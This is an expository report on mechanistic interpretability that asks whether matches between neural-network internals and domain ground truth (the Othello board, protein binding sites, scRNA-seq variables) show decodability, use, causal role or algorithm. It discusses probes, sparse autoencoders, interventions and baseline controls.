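# Whether agreement with domain ground truth validates mechanisms or only representations

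## Features, probes and ground truth

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. Researchers in the field often find that something inside a network corresponds to a fact that people know from elsewhere. A much-discussed example comes from Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move flips the opposing discs that it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network to predict a legal next move, using only 20 million lists of Othello moves. Each move was a token standing for the square where a player had put a disc, and the lists didn't include the board, the colours or the rules. From the numbers that the network computed while making its prediction, the researchers could tell whether nearly every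 square was empty, black or white. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports a similar result for seven language models.

The finding shows at least that the network contains recoverable information about the board. The network may not use this information to pick its moves, and it may not work out the board as a person would, by replaying the game and flipping discs one move at a time. Such a replay is unlikely because the network has only eight layers, and *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) points out that updating the board once per move would take 60 layers, one for each move in the longest game.

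A *ground truth* is a fact that people have established independently of the network and of the method used to interpret it. A *match* is a measured agreement between something inside the network and a ground truth. The question is whether a match proves that the information can be read out, that the network uses it, or that the network computes by a particular algorithm, meaning a particular sequence of operations from input to output.

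### What there is to look at inside a network

A neural network passes numbers representing its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, which are constants set during training, and then applies a simple nonlinear function. The intermediate results are called *activations*. In the Othello network, each layer produces 512 activations for each move so far.

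Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat it as the oddity of the field that researchers know the exact value of every weight, can repeat any run and can change any number along the way, yet do not understand the system. It is hard to understand because the 512 numbers come without labels.

The Othello network is a transformer, the same design that underlies most language models. Its *attention heads* carry information from one position in the sequence to another. For each position, a head assigns weights that add up to one across that position and all earlier ones, then retrieves the weighted average of what is stored there. Nanda and colleagues found that some heads in the Othello network put their weight only on the moves of the player whose turn it is, and others only on the opponent's. Each layer also has a multilayer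 perceptron, a small subnetwork that transforms the activations at each position separately. Heads and perceptrons both add their output to a running total called the residual stream. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes this stream as a kind of memory through which earlier layers pass information to later ones.

### Features, and two ways of finding them

A *feature* is a unit or direction in a network's activations that responds to some property of the input. A unit is a single activation. A direction is a set of fixed coefficients, one for each of the 512 activations, and the weighted sum they produce is high when the property is present. Nanda and colleagues found three such directions for every square of the Othello board: one for a disc belonging to the player whose turn it is, one for an opponent's disc and one for an empty square.

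Researchers moved from studying single units to studying directions because single units often respond to several unrelated things. One proposed explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network can store more features than it has units if only a few are active at a time. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) caution in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that "feature" has no satisfying formal definition and that the word covers several different ideas. This report uses a deliberately weak definition, under which a direction that responds to a property counts as a feature whether or not the rest of the network uses it.

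Even the property a feature represents is easy to misidentify. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, discuss a feature in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and to pictures of it. A feature for bridges in general, or for famous landmarks, would respond to these too. Anthropic's researchers therefore also tested the feature's specificity and found that its strongest activations occur only when this bridge is present.

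One way to find a feature is to train a *probe*, a small model that predicts a chosen variable from a network's activations. For the Othello network the variable is the state of a square, and the researchers supply the correct answer for many thousands of positions. A linear probe computes

softmax(*Wx*),

where *x* is the list of 512 activations and *W* contains three directions, one per possible state of the square. Each direction yields a score, and the softmax function turns the three scores into probabilities. A nonlinear probe puts an extra layer in between,

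softmax(*W*₁ ReLU(*W*₂*x*)),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With that extra layer the probe can pick up information that no single direction carries. The choice made a difference in Othello: Li and colleagues needed a nonlinear probe to recover black, white and empty squares, whereas Nanda and colleagues managed with a linear one once they asked for "mine" and "yours" in place of the two colours.

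A more flexible probe also makes the result harder to interpret. A short program can work out the board from the list of moves, so a sufficiently powerful probe could in principle do the same from activations that only preserve the list. A variable is therefore *decodable* only relative to a stated kind of probe.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) searches without labels. It rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a large learned dictionary,

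*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ,

where the *d*'s are the directions in the dictionary and the *f*'s are their strengths. The dictionary usually has far more entries than *x* has numbers. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and, at the same time, pushes nearly all the strengths to zero on any given input. The Golden Gate Bridge feature came out of an SAE in this way; nobody had asked for it. The reconstruction is never exact, and the loss can be large. Sharkey and colleagues cite a case in which researchers ran GPT-4 on the reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million entries, and its performance fell to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

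A probe is trained on the ground truth, so it can find only a variable that the researchers already had in mind. An SAE learns its dictionary first, and researchers then compare its features with the ground truth. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) describes this procedure for networks trained on chess and Othello, scoring the features by how well they reconstruct the true board. Both methods yield correlations. Sharkey and colleagues advise using probes only to generate hypotheses about what a network relies on, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, likewise treats SAE features as candidates that still need causal tests.

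### Ablation, patching and steering

Causal tests change activations or weights to see what depends on them. These changes are called *interventions*, and three kinds are common in the literature.

*Ablation* removes part of a model, most simply by setting its activations to zero, and records how the output changes. *Toward the Explainability of Protein Language Models for Sequence Design* (Hunklinger and Ferruz, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers deleted attention heads with no recognisable specialty from a transformer, and its performance hardly suffered. When performance does collapse, the result is harder to interpret. The later layers may never have received zeros from that part during training, so the unfamiliar input could have caused the collapse, rather than the missing information.

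*Patching* avoids some of this by using activations that the network really produced. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, define it as overwriting some activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input; the same technique also goes by the names interchange intervention, causal tracing and resample ablation. *PatchLens* (2026), a tool for explaining these methods to non-experts, has a simple example in three passes:

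1. The network completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the researcher saves its activations.
2. The network completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome".
3. The network runs on the Colosseum sentence again, but with the activations at one layer and one word replaced by those from the Eiffel Tower run.

If the answer now moves towards "Paris", the copied activations carried the information that distinguishes the two sentences. If the answer doesn't change, that information was elsewhere. The test can't detect anything the two runs have in common. Sharkey and colleagues give a similar example using the capitals of France and Italy, where patching can locate what separates Paris from Rome but not what makes the network output a city at all.

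*Steering* adds a direction to the activations or holds a feature at a chosen strength. Adding a direction *d* changes the activations from *x* to *x* + *αd*, where *α* sets the strength. Adding the "mine" direction for one square of the Othello board shifts the network's predictions towards moves that would be legal if the disc on that square had been flipped. Anthropic's researchers held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, and the model then described itself as the bridge when asked about its physical form.

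Results like these show that the network uses the information, beyond showing that it can be decoded, because changing the information inside the network changes the output in the predicted way. They do not show which algorithm produces that information. For example, if steering one square of the board changes the predicted moves exactly as the rules of Othello require, the network uses its information about that square, but the experiment does not show how it computed the square's state from the list of moves.

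### Facts about the world, the task and the network

Writers on interpretability use "ground truth" for facts of quite different sorts, and much confusion about what a match proves starts here.

Some ground truths are facts about the world that would hold even if nobody had ever trained a network. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and its binding site is the part where another molecule attaches. Protein language models train only on the chains, written as text, so the location of the binding site is outside their training data, as the board is for the Othello network. Hunklinger and Ferruz describe a study that compared the attention heads of such models with databases of known binding sites and with maps of which parts of the chain touch when the protein folds.

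Other ground truths are defined by the task itself. The moves and rules of Othello determine the state of the board without any measurement, so *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) sets the best score that any Othello probe could reach at exactly 1. Researchers can also generate as many correctly labelled examples as they like, which is a large part of the appeal of games. They still have small decisions to make. Chess networks often read a game character by character, and the 2024 study of SAEs on board games notes that the board has no clear true state in the middle of a move, for example after the "f" in "Nf3".

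Arithmetic supplies task facts of the same quality. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. The numbers therefore form a circle, whatever method is used to solve the problem. A person might add in the ordinary way and subtract twelve if the total is more than twelve. Sharkey and colleagues recall that a small transformer trained on modular addition instead learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which represents numbers by waves, and that researchers understood it only in retrospect. They had not been able to tell from their complete knowledge of the task which method they would find.

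Finally, there are facts about the network itself, which are available when a person or a program has set the weights on purpose. Tracr, a compiler built by Lindner and colleagues, turns a short human-readable program into the weights of a transformer that carries it out. One of their programs computes, at each position in a string of letters, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For the string "xacx" the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled network, a multilayer perceptron first writes a 1 at every "x" and a 0 everywhere else, and an attention head then averages these values over the positions so far. Of the 14 numbers in the residual stream at each position, 12 encode the input, one holds the "is this an x" value and one holds the fraction. Researchers can check any claim about how this network works against the program, part by part.

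No such check exists for the Othello network or for a protein model. Binding sites and board positions are facts about proteins and games, and only the program behind a compiled network is a fact about how the network computes. Hunklinger and Ferruz state that there are no ground-truth data on a protein model's actual decision process. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) see the same obstacle for the whole of mechanistic interpretability, since it is hard to validate a method for finding algorithms when the true algorithm is unknown. Training produces weights without an account of what they do, so for nearly every network of practical interest researchers must draw conclusions about the network from facts about the world or the task.

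## Deciding what a match is claimed to show

A researcher who reports a match may be making any of four claims, here ordered from weakest to strongest. The first is that a variable can be decoded from the activations. The second is that the network uses the variable. The third is that some component has a particular *causal role*, meaning that it performs a stated operation rather than just affecting the result. The fourth is that the network runs a stated algorithm.

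### Four claims about one square

One Othello position is enough to distinguish these claims. Suppose it is Black's turn, White has a disc on D6, and Black has one on E5. Black may play C7 because a disc there would trap the white one between C7 and E5. Suppose also that C7 traps nothing else, so the move is legal only because of the disc on D6. For the player to move, D6 is "yours" and E5 is "mine".

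| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The state of D6 is decodable by a linear probe | A linear probe trained on some games reads D6 correctly in others | Linear probes do no better than always guessing the commonest state |
| The network uses the state of D6 | When researchers change D6 from "yours" to "mine" in the activations, the network predicts the moves that would be legal on the changed board, so C7 drops out | C7 stays, although the activations no longer show a white disc on D6 |
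| A certain unit has the role of detecting the trap on D6 | The unit is active only when D6 is "yours" and E5 is "mine", and silencing it lowers the score of C7 alone | The unit is also active when D6 is "mine", or silencing it lowers the scores of unrelated moves |
| The network first works out the whole board and then checks each empty square for a trap | The intermediate results appear in that order, and changing one of them changes those that depend on it | The network settles on C7 before it has worked out D6, or without doing so |

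Decodability concerns what an outsider can read from the activations. The claims about use, role and algorithm are *realist claims*, meaning claims that a feature or mechanism is part of how the network computes and not only a useful description of that computation.

A successful probe proves more than a failed one disproves. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, explains why with the help of mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

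*I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*).

Here *Z* is the state of D6 and *h* the activations. *H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the square before anyone looks at the activations, and *H*(*Z* | *h*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected cross-entropy error is at least *H*(*Z* | *h*), so a low error guarantees that the activations carry a lot of information about the square. If the three states of D6 were equally likely, *H*(*Z*) would be about 1.58 bits, and a probe with an average error of 0.10 bits would show that the activations carry at least 1.48 bits. A high error doesn't show that the activations carry little information, because another probe might do better, as the nonlinear probes did in Othello.

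The claim about a unit's role needs a test that distinguishes it from other explanations. The unit in the table might promote C7 whenever there is any disc on D6. Silencing it would then lower C7's score in the original position, just as it would if the unit detected the trap. A position with a black disc on D6 would distinguish the two explanations, because the unit should be active there if it responds to any disc but inactive if it detects the trap.

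Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two standards for explaining a network's algorithm. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the network. It has explanatory faithfulness if its intermediate results also match the network's activations at each layer. Matching outputs can't establish which algorithm the network uses, since many different programs correctly list the legal moves in an Othello position.

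### The argument from coincidence

Most reported matches include a probe result but no intervention, but many people still find them convincing evidence that the network uses the variable. Beckmann and Queloz retell a story that shows why. Two friends often play Othello near a window and call out their moves. A crow outside, which can hear them but can't see the board, starts calling out moves too, nearly all of them legal. On the crow's perch, the friends find two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that shows the current position of their game. They rearrange the seeds, and the crow calls out a move that is legal only in the new arrangement.

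Even before anyone intervenes on the Othello network's activations, realists can argue that the board is not there by accident. The network never saw a board, yet a probe recovers one from its activations. Memory doesn't explain this, because the network also predicts legal moves in branches of the game that Li, Hopkins and colleagues withheld from its training, such as every game that opens with C5, a quarter of all possible games. Training changes the weights only in ways that improve prediction, and Beckmann and Queloz hold that a network will never learn a distinction that doesn't improve its predictions. If so, the board must help the network choose moves, since its presence would otherwise be a strange coincidence.

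Beckmann and Queloz strengthen the argument in reply to an objection. They say the Othello board is too neatly arranged in the activations to be there only in the weak sense that jet streams are in a climate model. A suitable classifier could find jet streams in the climate model's numbers even if no variable stood for one, and nobody would conclude that the model understands jet streams. Linear probes can read the Othello board, although a deep network could easily have scattered the information in a form that no linear probe could find. The directions for neighbouring squares also lie close together, so a flat projection of them reproduces the rows and columns of the board. An ordinary computer program would not need to store neighbouring squares near each other.

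The layout is weaker evidence than the linear probes. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that they didn't test whether the network relies on this spatial arrangement. Li, Hopkins and colleagues saw a fainter, more jumbled version of it even with probes trained on random projections of the moves, so some of the pattern may come from the probing method.

Their remaining argument is that interventions on the board change the predicted moves, which corresponds to rearranging the seeds. This is by far the best evidence of the three, and it makes the appeal to coincidence unnecessary. If changing D6 inside the network removes C7 from its predictions, researchers know that the network uses the state of D6, whether or not it was surprising to find it there. The argument from coincidence is needed only where nobody has intervened, and there are three replies to it in that case.

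**The input may already carry the variable.** The list of moves fully determines the Othello board, so the input contains all the information about the board. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, point out that processing can at best preserve the information in a signal. A network that passed the list of moves along unchanged would carry just as much information about the square D6 as the real one does. Only the format of that information can be surprising, in this case that a linear probe is enough to read it.

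Sometimes the convenient format is already in the input as well. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives two examples. The first is that counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear model of relationships such as that between a country and its capital. The second is Floris Takens's theorem about systems that change over time. If a system has *n* variables and an observer records only one number at each moment, then under mild conditions 2*n* + 1 successive readings are enough to reconstruct a smoothly distorted copy of the whole system. A network that learns to predict the next reading might therefore appear to have discovered the hidden variables, even though its input already contained a copy of them.

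**Training may leave by-products.** Networks probably don't learn only what helps with their training task. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite experiments in which language models encoded linguistic properties that their training task didn't require. Baker and colleagues describe an image classifier that was trained only to name objects, but a linear probe can read the object's pose from its middle layers. Pose might be a step towards recognising the object or a by-product of some other step, and probing can't show which. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add that linear probes become powerful when there are many activations to combine, so some linear map will probably pick out some simple aspect of the world even if the later layers never use it. Ablation experiments have found features that match a ground truth but make no difference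 to the output.

**Several algorithms can share one representation.** Even proof that a network uses a variable doesn't establish which algorithm it runs. For example, two networks may arrange numbers in the same circle but add them in different ways.

The argument from coincidence still has some value. It is most persuasive when a simple probe succeeds on the activations and an equally simple probe fails on the raw input, because then the network must have put the variable into that form. At best, the argument makes it likely that the network uses the variable, but it gives no evidence about which algorithm the network runs.

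### What it takes to represent something

Neuroscientists faced this problem before interpretability researchers did. They train classifiers to tell from a pattern of brain activity what a person is looking at, and often treat successful decoding as strong evidence that the pattern represents what was decoded. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call this inference the decoder's dictum. They argue that the dictum is false as it stands and that decodability is a poor guide to what neural activity represents, although they suggest how to improve on it. Hu and colleagues cite a finding that an object's category can be decoded across broad parts of the human visual system, but that only some of those signals predict how people categorise it.

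A decoder may also succeed with a scheme that the system doesn't use. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* reports a simulation in which a decoder recovered the binary form of numbers from their decimal features. Because the two systems map systematically onto each other (13 in decimal is 1101 in binary), successful decoding doesn't show which one a brain or network uses. Similarly, a probe in Othello can succeed with "black" and "white" even though "mine" and "yours" is the simpler format, because anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between the two.

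Harding draws on the philosophy of cognitive science to say what else a representation needs. Activations represent a property, on her account, if they meet three criteria:

- *Information*: the activations carry information about the property.
- *Use*: the network uses that information to perform its task.
- *Misrepresentation*: the activations could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

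A good probe is enough to establish Information. For Use, Harding requires an intervention that reduces the information about the property, leaves everything else as it was and makes the network perform worse. Reducing the information is difficult to verify because nobody knows how the later layers read the activations. Harding therefore uses probes as a proxy for those layers. The intervention has to make every plausible successful probe less certain, and she counts small linear probes as the most plausible. Sparing other information in the same activations is also difficult. Her example is a language model filling the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us". To prefer "waves" to "wave", the model may need the information that "man" is singular and that "man" is the subject. An intervention meant to remove the first fact might damage the second, and worse performance would then not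 show that the model used the first. Similarly, in Othello, an intervention on D6 that also degraded the information about E5 would remove C7 from the predicted moves because of the damage to E5.

Harding includes Misrepresentation because researchers want to explain failures as well as successes. A language model might classify "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because its activations represent "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation makes sense only if activations can be wrong about parts of speech. She proposes a second intervention, which corrects the mistaken information. If the Othello network predicted an illegal move, and correcting its representation of square D6 removed that move from its predictions, the wrong representation would explain the mistake.

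Baker and colleagues, a group of philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, don't choose a single definition of representation, and say they might not agree on one. They sort existing definitions into three levels. At Level 1, any internal state that carries information about something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. At Level 2, the information must also be useful for the system's goals or be in a format the system could read. The signals leaving the retina contain an object's identity, but not in a readable format, because they need much more processing before a simple decoder can find it. Linear probes are a typical Level 2 method because they test for a usable format. Level 3 requires the state to influence later processing or behaviour.

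Researchers may reach Level 3 without knowing what a state represents. They have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain responds to small dark moving spots and controls how the frog snaps at prey, but they still debate what exactly the region represents and in what format. Similarly, if deleting a layer of the Othello network ruined its play, that would show that the layer matters but not that it represented the board. Agreement with ground truth helps here because it gives researchers a specific hypothesis about what the state represents, which they can then test with an intervention.

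### World models

The phrase "world model" often appears in reports of matches, and many readers take it to mean that a network simulates its surroundings. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg propose a definition that is narrower in some respects and more demanding in others. They divide a network into a first part *f*₁, which turns the input into activations, and a second part *f*₂, which turns the activations into the output. The activations contain a model of the world if a simple function *g*, such as a linear probe, satisfies

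*φ*(*w*) = *g*(*f*₁(*α*(*w*)))

for every state *w* of the world. Here *α* turns the world into the network's input and *φ* gives a simplified description of the world. In Othello, *w* is a game in progress, *α* writes down its moves and *φ* gives the board. The equation holds if the probe's reading of the activations agrees with the real board.

So far this describes only a successful probe. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add three conditions to rule out trivial cases. The model is *learned* if no equally simple function could compute it from the raw input. It is *emergent* if no equally simple function could compute it from the output. A probe that detects whether C7 is legal fails this condition, because the answer is already in the network's output. The model is *causal* if its state predicts some varying aspect of the output.

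Li, Viégas and Wattenberg take their example of a causal model from a network trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its units tracked whether a review was positive or negative. The network wrote negative text when researchers fixed this unit at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one. The unit is therefore a causal model of the reviewer's mood. A causally complete model would determine the entire output, and this unit falls far short of that because mood alone doesn't determine the next character. Li et al. expect to find causally complete models only in networks trained on artificial tasks, and name modular addition as a candidate.

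### From use to a mechanism

Most philosophical definitions of representation go no further than how a representation is used. Hu and colleagues also consider the *mechanism*, which consists of the components, their causal roles and their organisation. They compare the history of neuroscience with recent work on networks and set out five principles, starting from the premise that every result depends partly on how researchers measured it. Activation patching, for instance, can give different answers depending on how researchers corrupt the input and score the output.

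1. *Treat the object of explanation as a hypothesis.* Researchers who look for single units will tend to explain a network by single units. In the prefrontal cortex, information about a task remains decodable after researchers exclude all the individually selective neurons, so a study of those neurons alone would miss how the information is organised.
2. *Distinguish represented information from information that the computation uses.* This is the step from the first claim in the table to the second.
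3. *Distinguish causal relevance from causal role.* When researchers suddenly silence a certain region in the brain of a zebra finch, the bird's singing is disrupted immediately. When they destroy the same region permanently, the singing recovers. The sudden silencing had disturbed other circuits further along, and so gave a misleading picture of what the region itself does.
4. *Distinguish roles from organisation.* While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons on both sides of its motor cortex show activity that predicts the movement. If researchers briefly silence one side, its activity soon returns to the right pattern. If they silence both sides, it doesn't recover before the waiting period ends. Each side can therefore keep the plan and restore it to the other.
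5. *Look for what stays the same.* Across different stages of training and sizes of model, some networks appear to keep the same algorithm while the components that carry it out change. In such cases, an explanation in terms of particular components would be too detailed.

The mouse experiment shows how a failed ablation can mislead. Someone who had silenced only one side might have concluded that it played no part in planning the movement. A claim about an algorithm therefore has to cover both what each component does and how components depend on and substitute for one another. Hu and colleagues recommend working through the principles repeatedly, because learning how the components are organised may show researchers that they began with the wrong ones.

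### Disagreements about facts and about words

Suppose a linear probe reads D6 almost perfectly and nobody has yet intervened on the network. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) discusses theories on which representing something means carrying information about it. By that standard, the network represents the disc on D6. Harding would not call this a representation until an intervention had shown that the network uses the information. Baker and colleagues would call it a representation at Level 2 and leave Level 3 open. They could all expect the same result from every further experiment, so their disagreement is about the word "representation".

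The dispute over Harding's third criterion, misrepresentation, is of the same kind. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out of its definition, arguing that it isn't needed to diagnose a representation, and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls it redundant for its own purposes. Beckmann and Queloz credit the Othello network with a form of understanding, while Li, Viégas and Wattenberg think that asking whether a network "understands" its input invites confusion. Yet both groups accept that the network has an internal model of the board and treat interventions as the way to test whether such a model affects the output.

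They also agree that the board doesn't explain everything the network does. Beckmann and Queloz report that the network seems to rely less on the board in the last moves of a game, possibly because simpler rules of thumb take less computation once few squares are left. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg conclude that the network combines a world model with brittle heuristics. How much of its behaviour depends on each is a factual question, and the answer would help test the claim that the network always works out the whole board first. Whether networks often learn variables that they never use is also a factual question, and the experiments that Hu and colleagues cite are evidence against Beckmann and Queloz's premise.

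A deeper disagreement is about whether a network has a single correct explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi maintain that a network's internal structure contains a unique explanation of its behaviour, which researchers can aim to extract. Hu and colleagues observe that SAEs don't divide activations into features in a unique way. Both could be right if there is a single mechanism that current tools can't identify. But if several sets of features describe the activations equally well, researchers will naturally notice the set that matches what they already know, and the match will be weaker evidence that the network computes with those features.

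## Comparing a match with simple baselines

A probe's score means little until researchers compare it with something. Suppose a probe reads one square of the Othello board correctly 80% of the time. If the square is empty in 75% of the positions tested, a probe that always answered "empty" would do nearly as well. Scores for numerical variables have the same problem. Researchers usually report them as

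*R*² = 1 − (mean squared error of the predictions) / (variance of the variable),

so that always predicting the average gives 0 and perfect prediction gives 1. An *R*² of 0.6 may be impressive for a variable that is hard to work out from the input, and worthless for one that anybody could estimate just as well from the input's length.

A probe should at least beat a constant guess. Even if it does, the probe may have learned the answers by itself, an untrained network might have given the same result, or an obvious property of the input may be enough to predict the variable. With a large dictionary of features, the match may also be due to chance. Each of these possibilities needs a separate comparison.

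### Random labels

To find out how much a probe can learn by itself, researchers can give it a task with meaningless answers. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to label the words of English sentences with their parts of speech, using activations from ELMo, an early language model. They then built a *control task* by assigning each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 labels at random. If "dog" happened to draw the label for adverbs, it counted as an adverb in every sentence. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang define

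selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Because the second probe was almost as good at learning random labels, its high score on the real task is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely lowered its accuracy on parts of speech. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training and was the most popular way of restraining probes, didn't reliably help.

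Selectivity can also change where a network appears to hold some information. Linear probes labelled parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which a probe can use to predict the labels.

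Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that control tasks are too unlike language. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the best possible probe is one that purely memorises. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests the assumption that a control score depends only on the probe. When the researchers replaced the trained language model with a random one, accuracy on the control task dropped substantially, although the labels were equally meaningless for both models. Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the activations, and it doesn't cleanly separate their contributions.

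A control also has to preserve any shortcut the probe might use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which of a language model's internal states lead to success on a task. Success is more common at some positions in the text than at others, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but broke the link between labels and individual questions. All 50 main probes scored higher with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

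*Refit the Probe* (2026) reports a much clearer result on a parity task, in which the answer depends on whether a count is odd or even. Probes trained on labels from the wrong sequences scored between 49.8% and 50.2%, where guessing gives 50%. The real probes scored at least 99.97%, so they were clearly reading something in the activations, but this comparison doesn't show whether training put it there.

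### Untrained networks

A network with random weights still preserves much of the information in its input. The same word produces the same pattern at the first layer every time, and random multiplication scrambles the pattern without erasing it. An untrained copy of a network is therefore a useful baseline, and comparisons with it have raised doubts about SAEs.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained SAEs on the same models before any training, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers with the same mean and variance. As a negative control, they gave each word in the trained models' input a new random vector every time it appeared.

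They scored the features with a common automatic method. A language model reads examples of text on which a feature is active and writes a description of the feature. It then uses the description to judge whether the words marked in other examples are those on which the feature was active. A feature scores highly if these judgements are correct. In the largest model they tested, the scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped, while those for the negative control were close to chance. The gap between trained and randomised networks was wider in the smaller models.

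Random networks probably score well because the text has a simple structure that they preserve or even sharpen. Heap and colleagues found that features from randomised networks, in late layers as well as early ones, tended to respond to one word or a handful of words, which makes them easy to describe accurately. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they stood for something more abstract. The automatic score didn't reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues conclude only that a high average score doesn't show that SAEs have found something the network learned, not that SAEs find nothing in trained networks.

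A comparison with domain ground truth can better distinguish trained networks from random ones. The 2024 study of SAEs on board games found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess networks than from ones with random weights. Heap and colleagues point out that a useful chess concept such as a knight fork, in which one knight attacks two pieces at once, needn't be rare the way a particular word is in text. A fork also involves several pieces, so a feature that responds to a single token probably wouldn't match it.

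Researchers can also randomise parts of the SAE and leave the network unchanged. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept parts of an SAE at or near their random starting values and trained the rest. One version froze the directions in the dictionary, another let them move only a little, and a third froze the part that determines which inputs activate each feature. On real language models, these restricted SAEs came close to normal ones. They scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal SAEs, and 0.69 against 0.72 on a test of how well single features match known concepts such as sentiment. When the researchers used features to edit facts in the model, the restricted SAEs scored 0.73 against 0.72.

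The same researchers also made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time, so they could check an SAE's dictionary directly. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types of SAE captured 71% of the variance in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the directions the SAEs found were among the most frequent. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well with a dictionary that is mostly wrong.

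### Floors, ceilings and headroom

Even in a trained network, a selective probe may succeed because something simple in the input predicts the variable. *How High Is 0.6?*, an October 2026 preprint by Pranjal Garg, an independent researcher, proposes reading every probe score against two reference points. The *floor* is the best score that a stated set of simple inputs can give, and the *ceiling* is the best score that the full input allows. If *T* is the variable, *O* the simple inputs and *I* the full input,

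floor = 1 − E[Var(*T* | *O*)] / Var(*T*)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(*T* | *I*)] / Var(*T*).

Var(*T* | *O*) is the variance that remains in *T* for someone who knows only the simple inputs, and E averages it over all cases. The gap between floor and ceiling is the *headroom*, and a probe's result becomes

share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg applies this to scGPT, a model trained on single-cell RNA sequencing data. The technique counts the RNA molecules from each gene in each cell. For any one gene the counts differ between cells, partly because the cells really differ and partly because the machine samples only some of the molecules. The sampling noise shrinks as the *sequencing depth* increases, meaning that the machine reads more molecules. Garg's variable combines the two sources of variation:

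*T* = log Σ 1 / (1/*dᵢ* + *b*),

where *dᵢ* is the depth for the gene in cell *i*, 1/*dᵢ* is the sampling noise and *b* is the biological variation. *T* is high when the cells together give a precise estimate of the gene's average activity. The depths are the simple inputs. The full input adds the counts, from which it is possible to estimate *b*.

Nobody knows the true *b* for real cells, so Garg split each dataset in half at random. Garg used one half to estimate *b* for calculating the variable, and the other for the inputs to scGPT and to the floor and ceiling. Without the split, the ceiling could have been high simply because it repeated the calculation that produced the variable.

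| Dataset | Floor | Ceiling | Probe on scGPT | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 human blood cells | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 57% |
| 20,000 blood cells pooled from several donors | 0.13 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 52% |
| Breast tumour cells | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.35 | 28% |
| Lung tumour cells | 0.06 | 0.86 | 0.44 | 47% |

scGPT recovered (0.81 − 0.60) / (0.97 − 0.60), or 57%, of the headroom in the first dataset and (0.57 − 0.13) / (0.97 − 0.13), or 52%, in the second. Most of the difference between the raw scores comes from the floor, so they exaggerate how much better scGPT represents the variable in the first dataset. On simulated genes, a raw score of 0.60 recovered 70% of the headroom, more than the 0.81 did on real blood cells.

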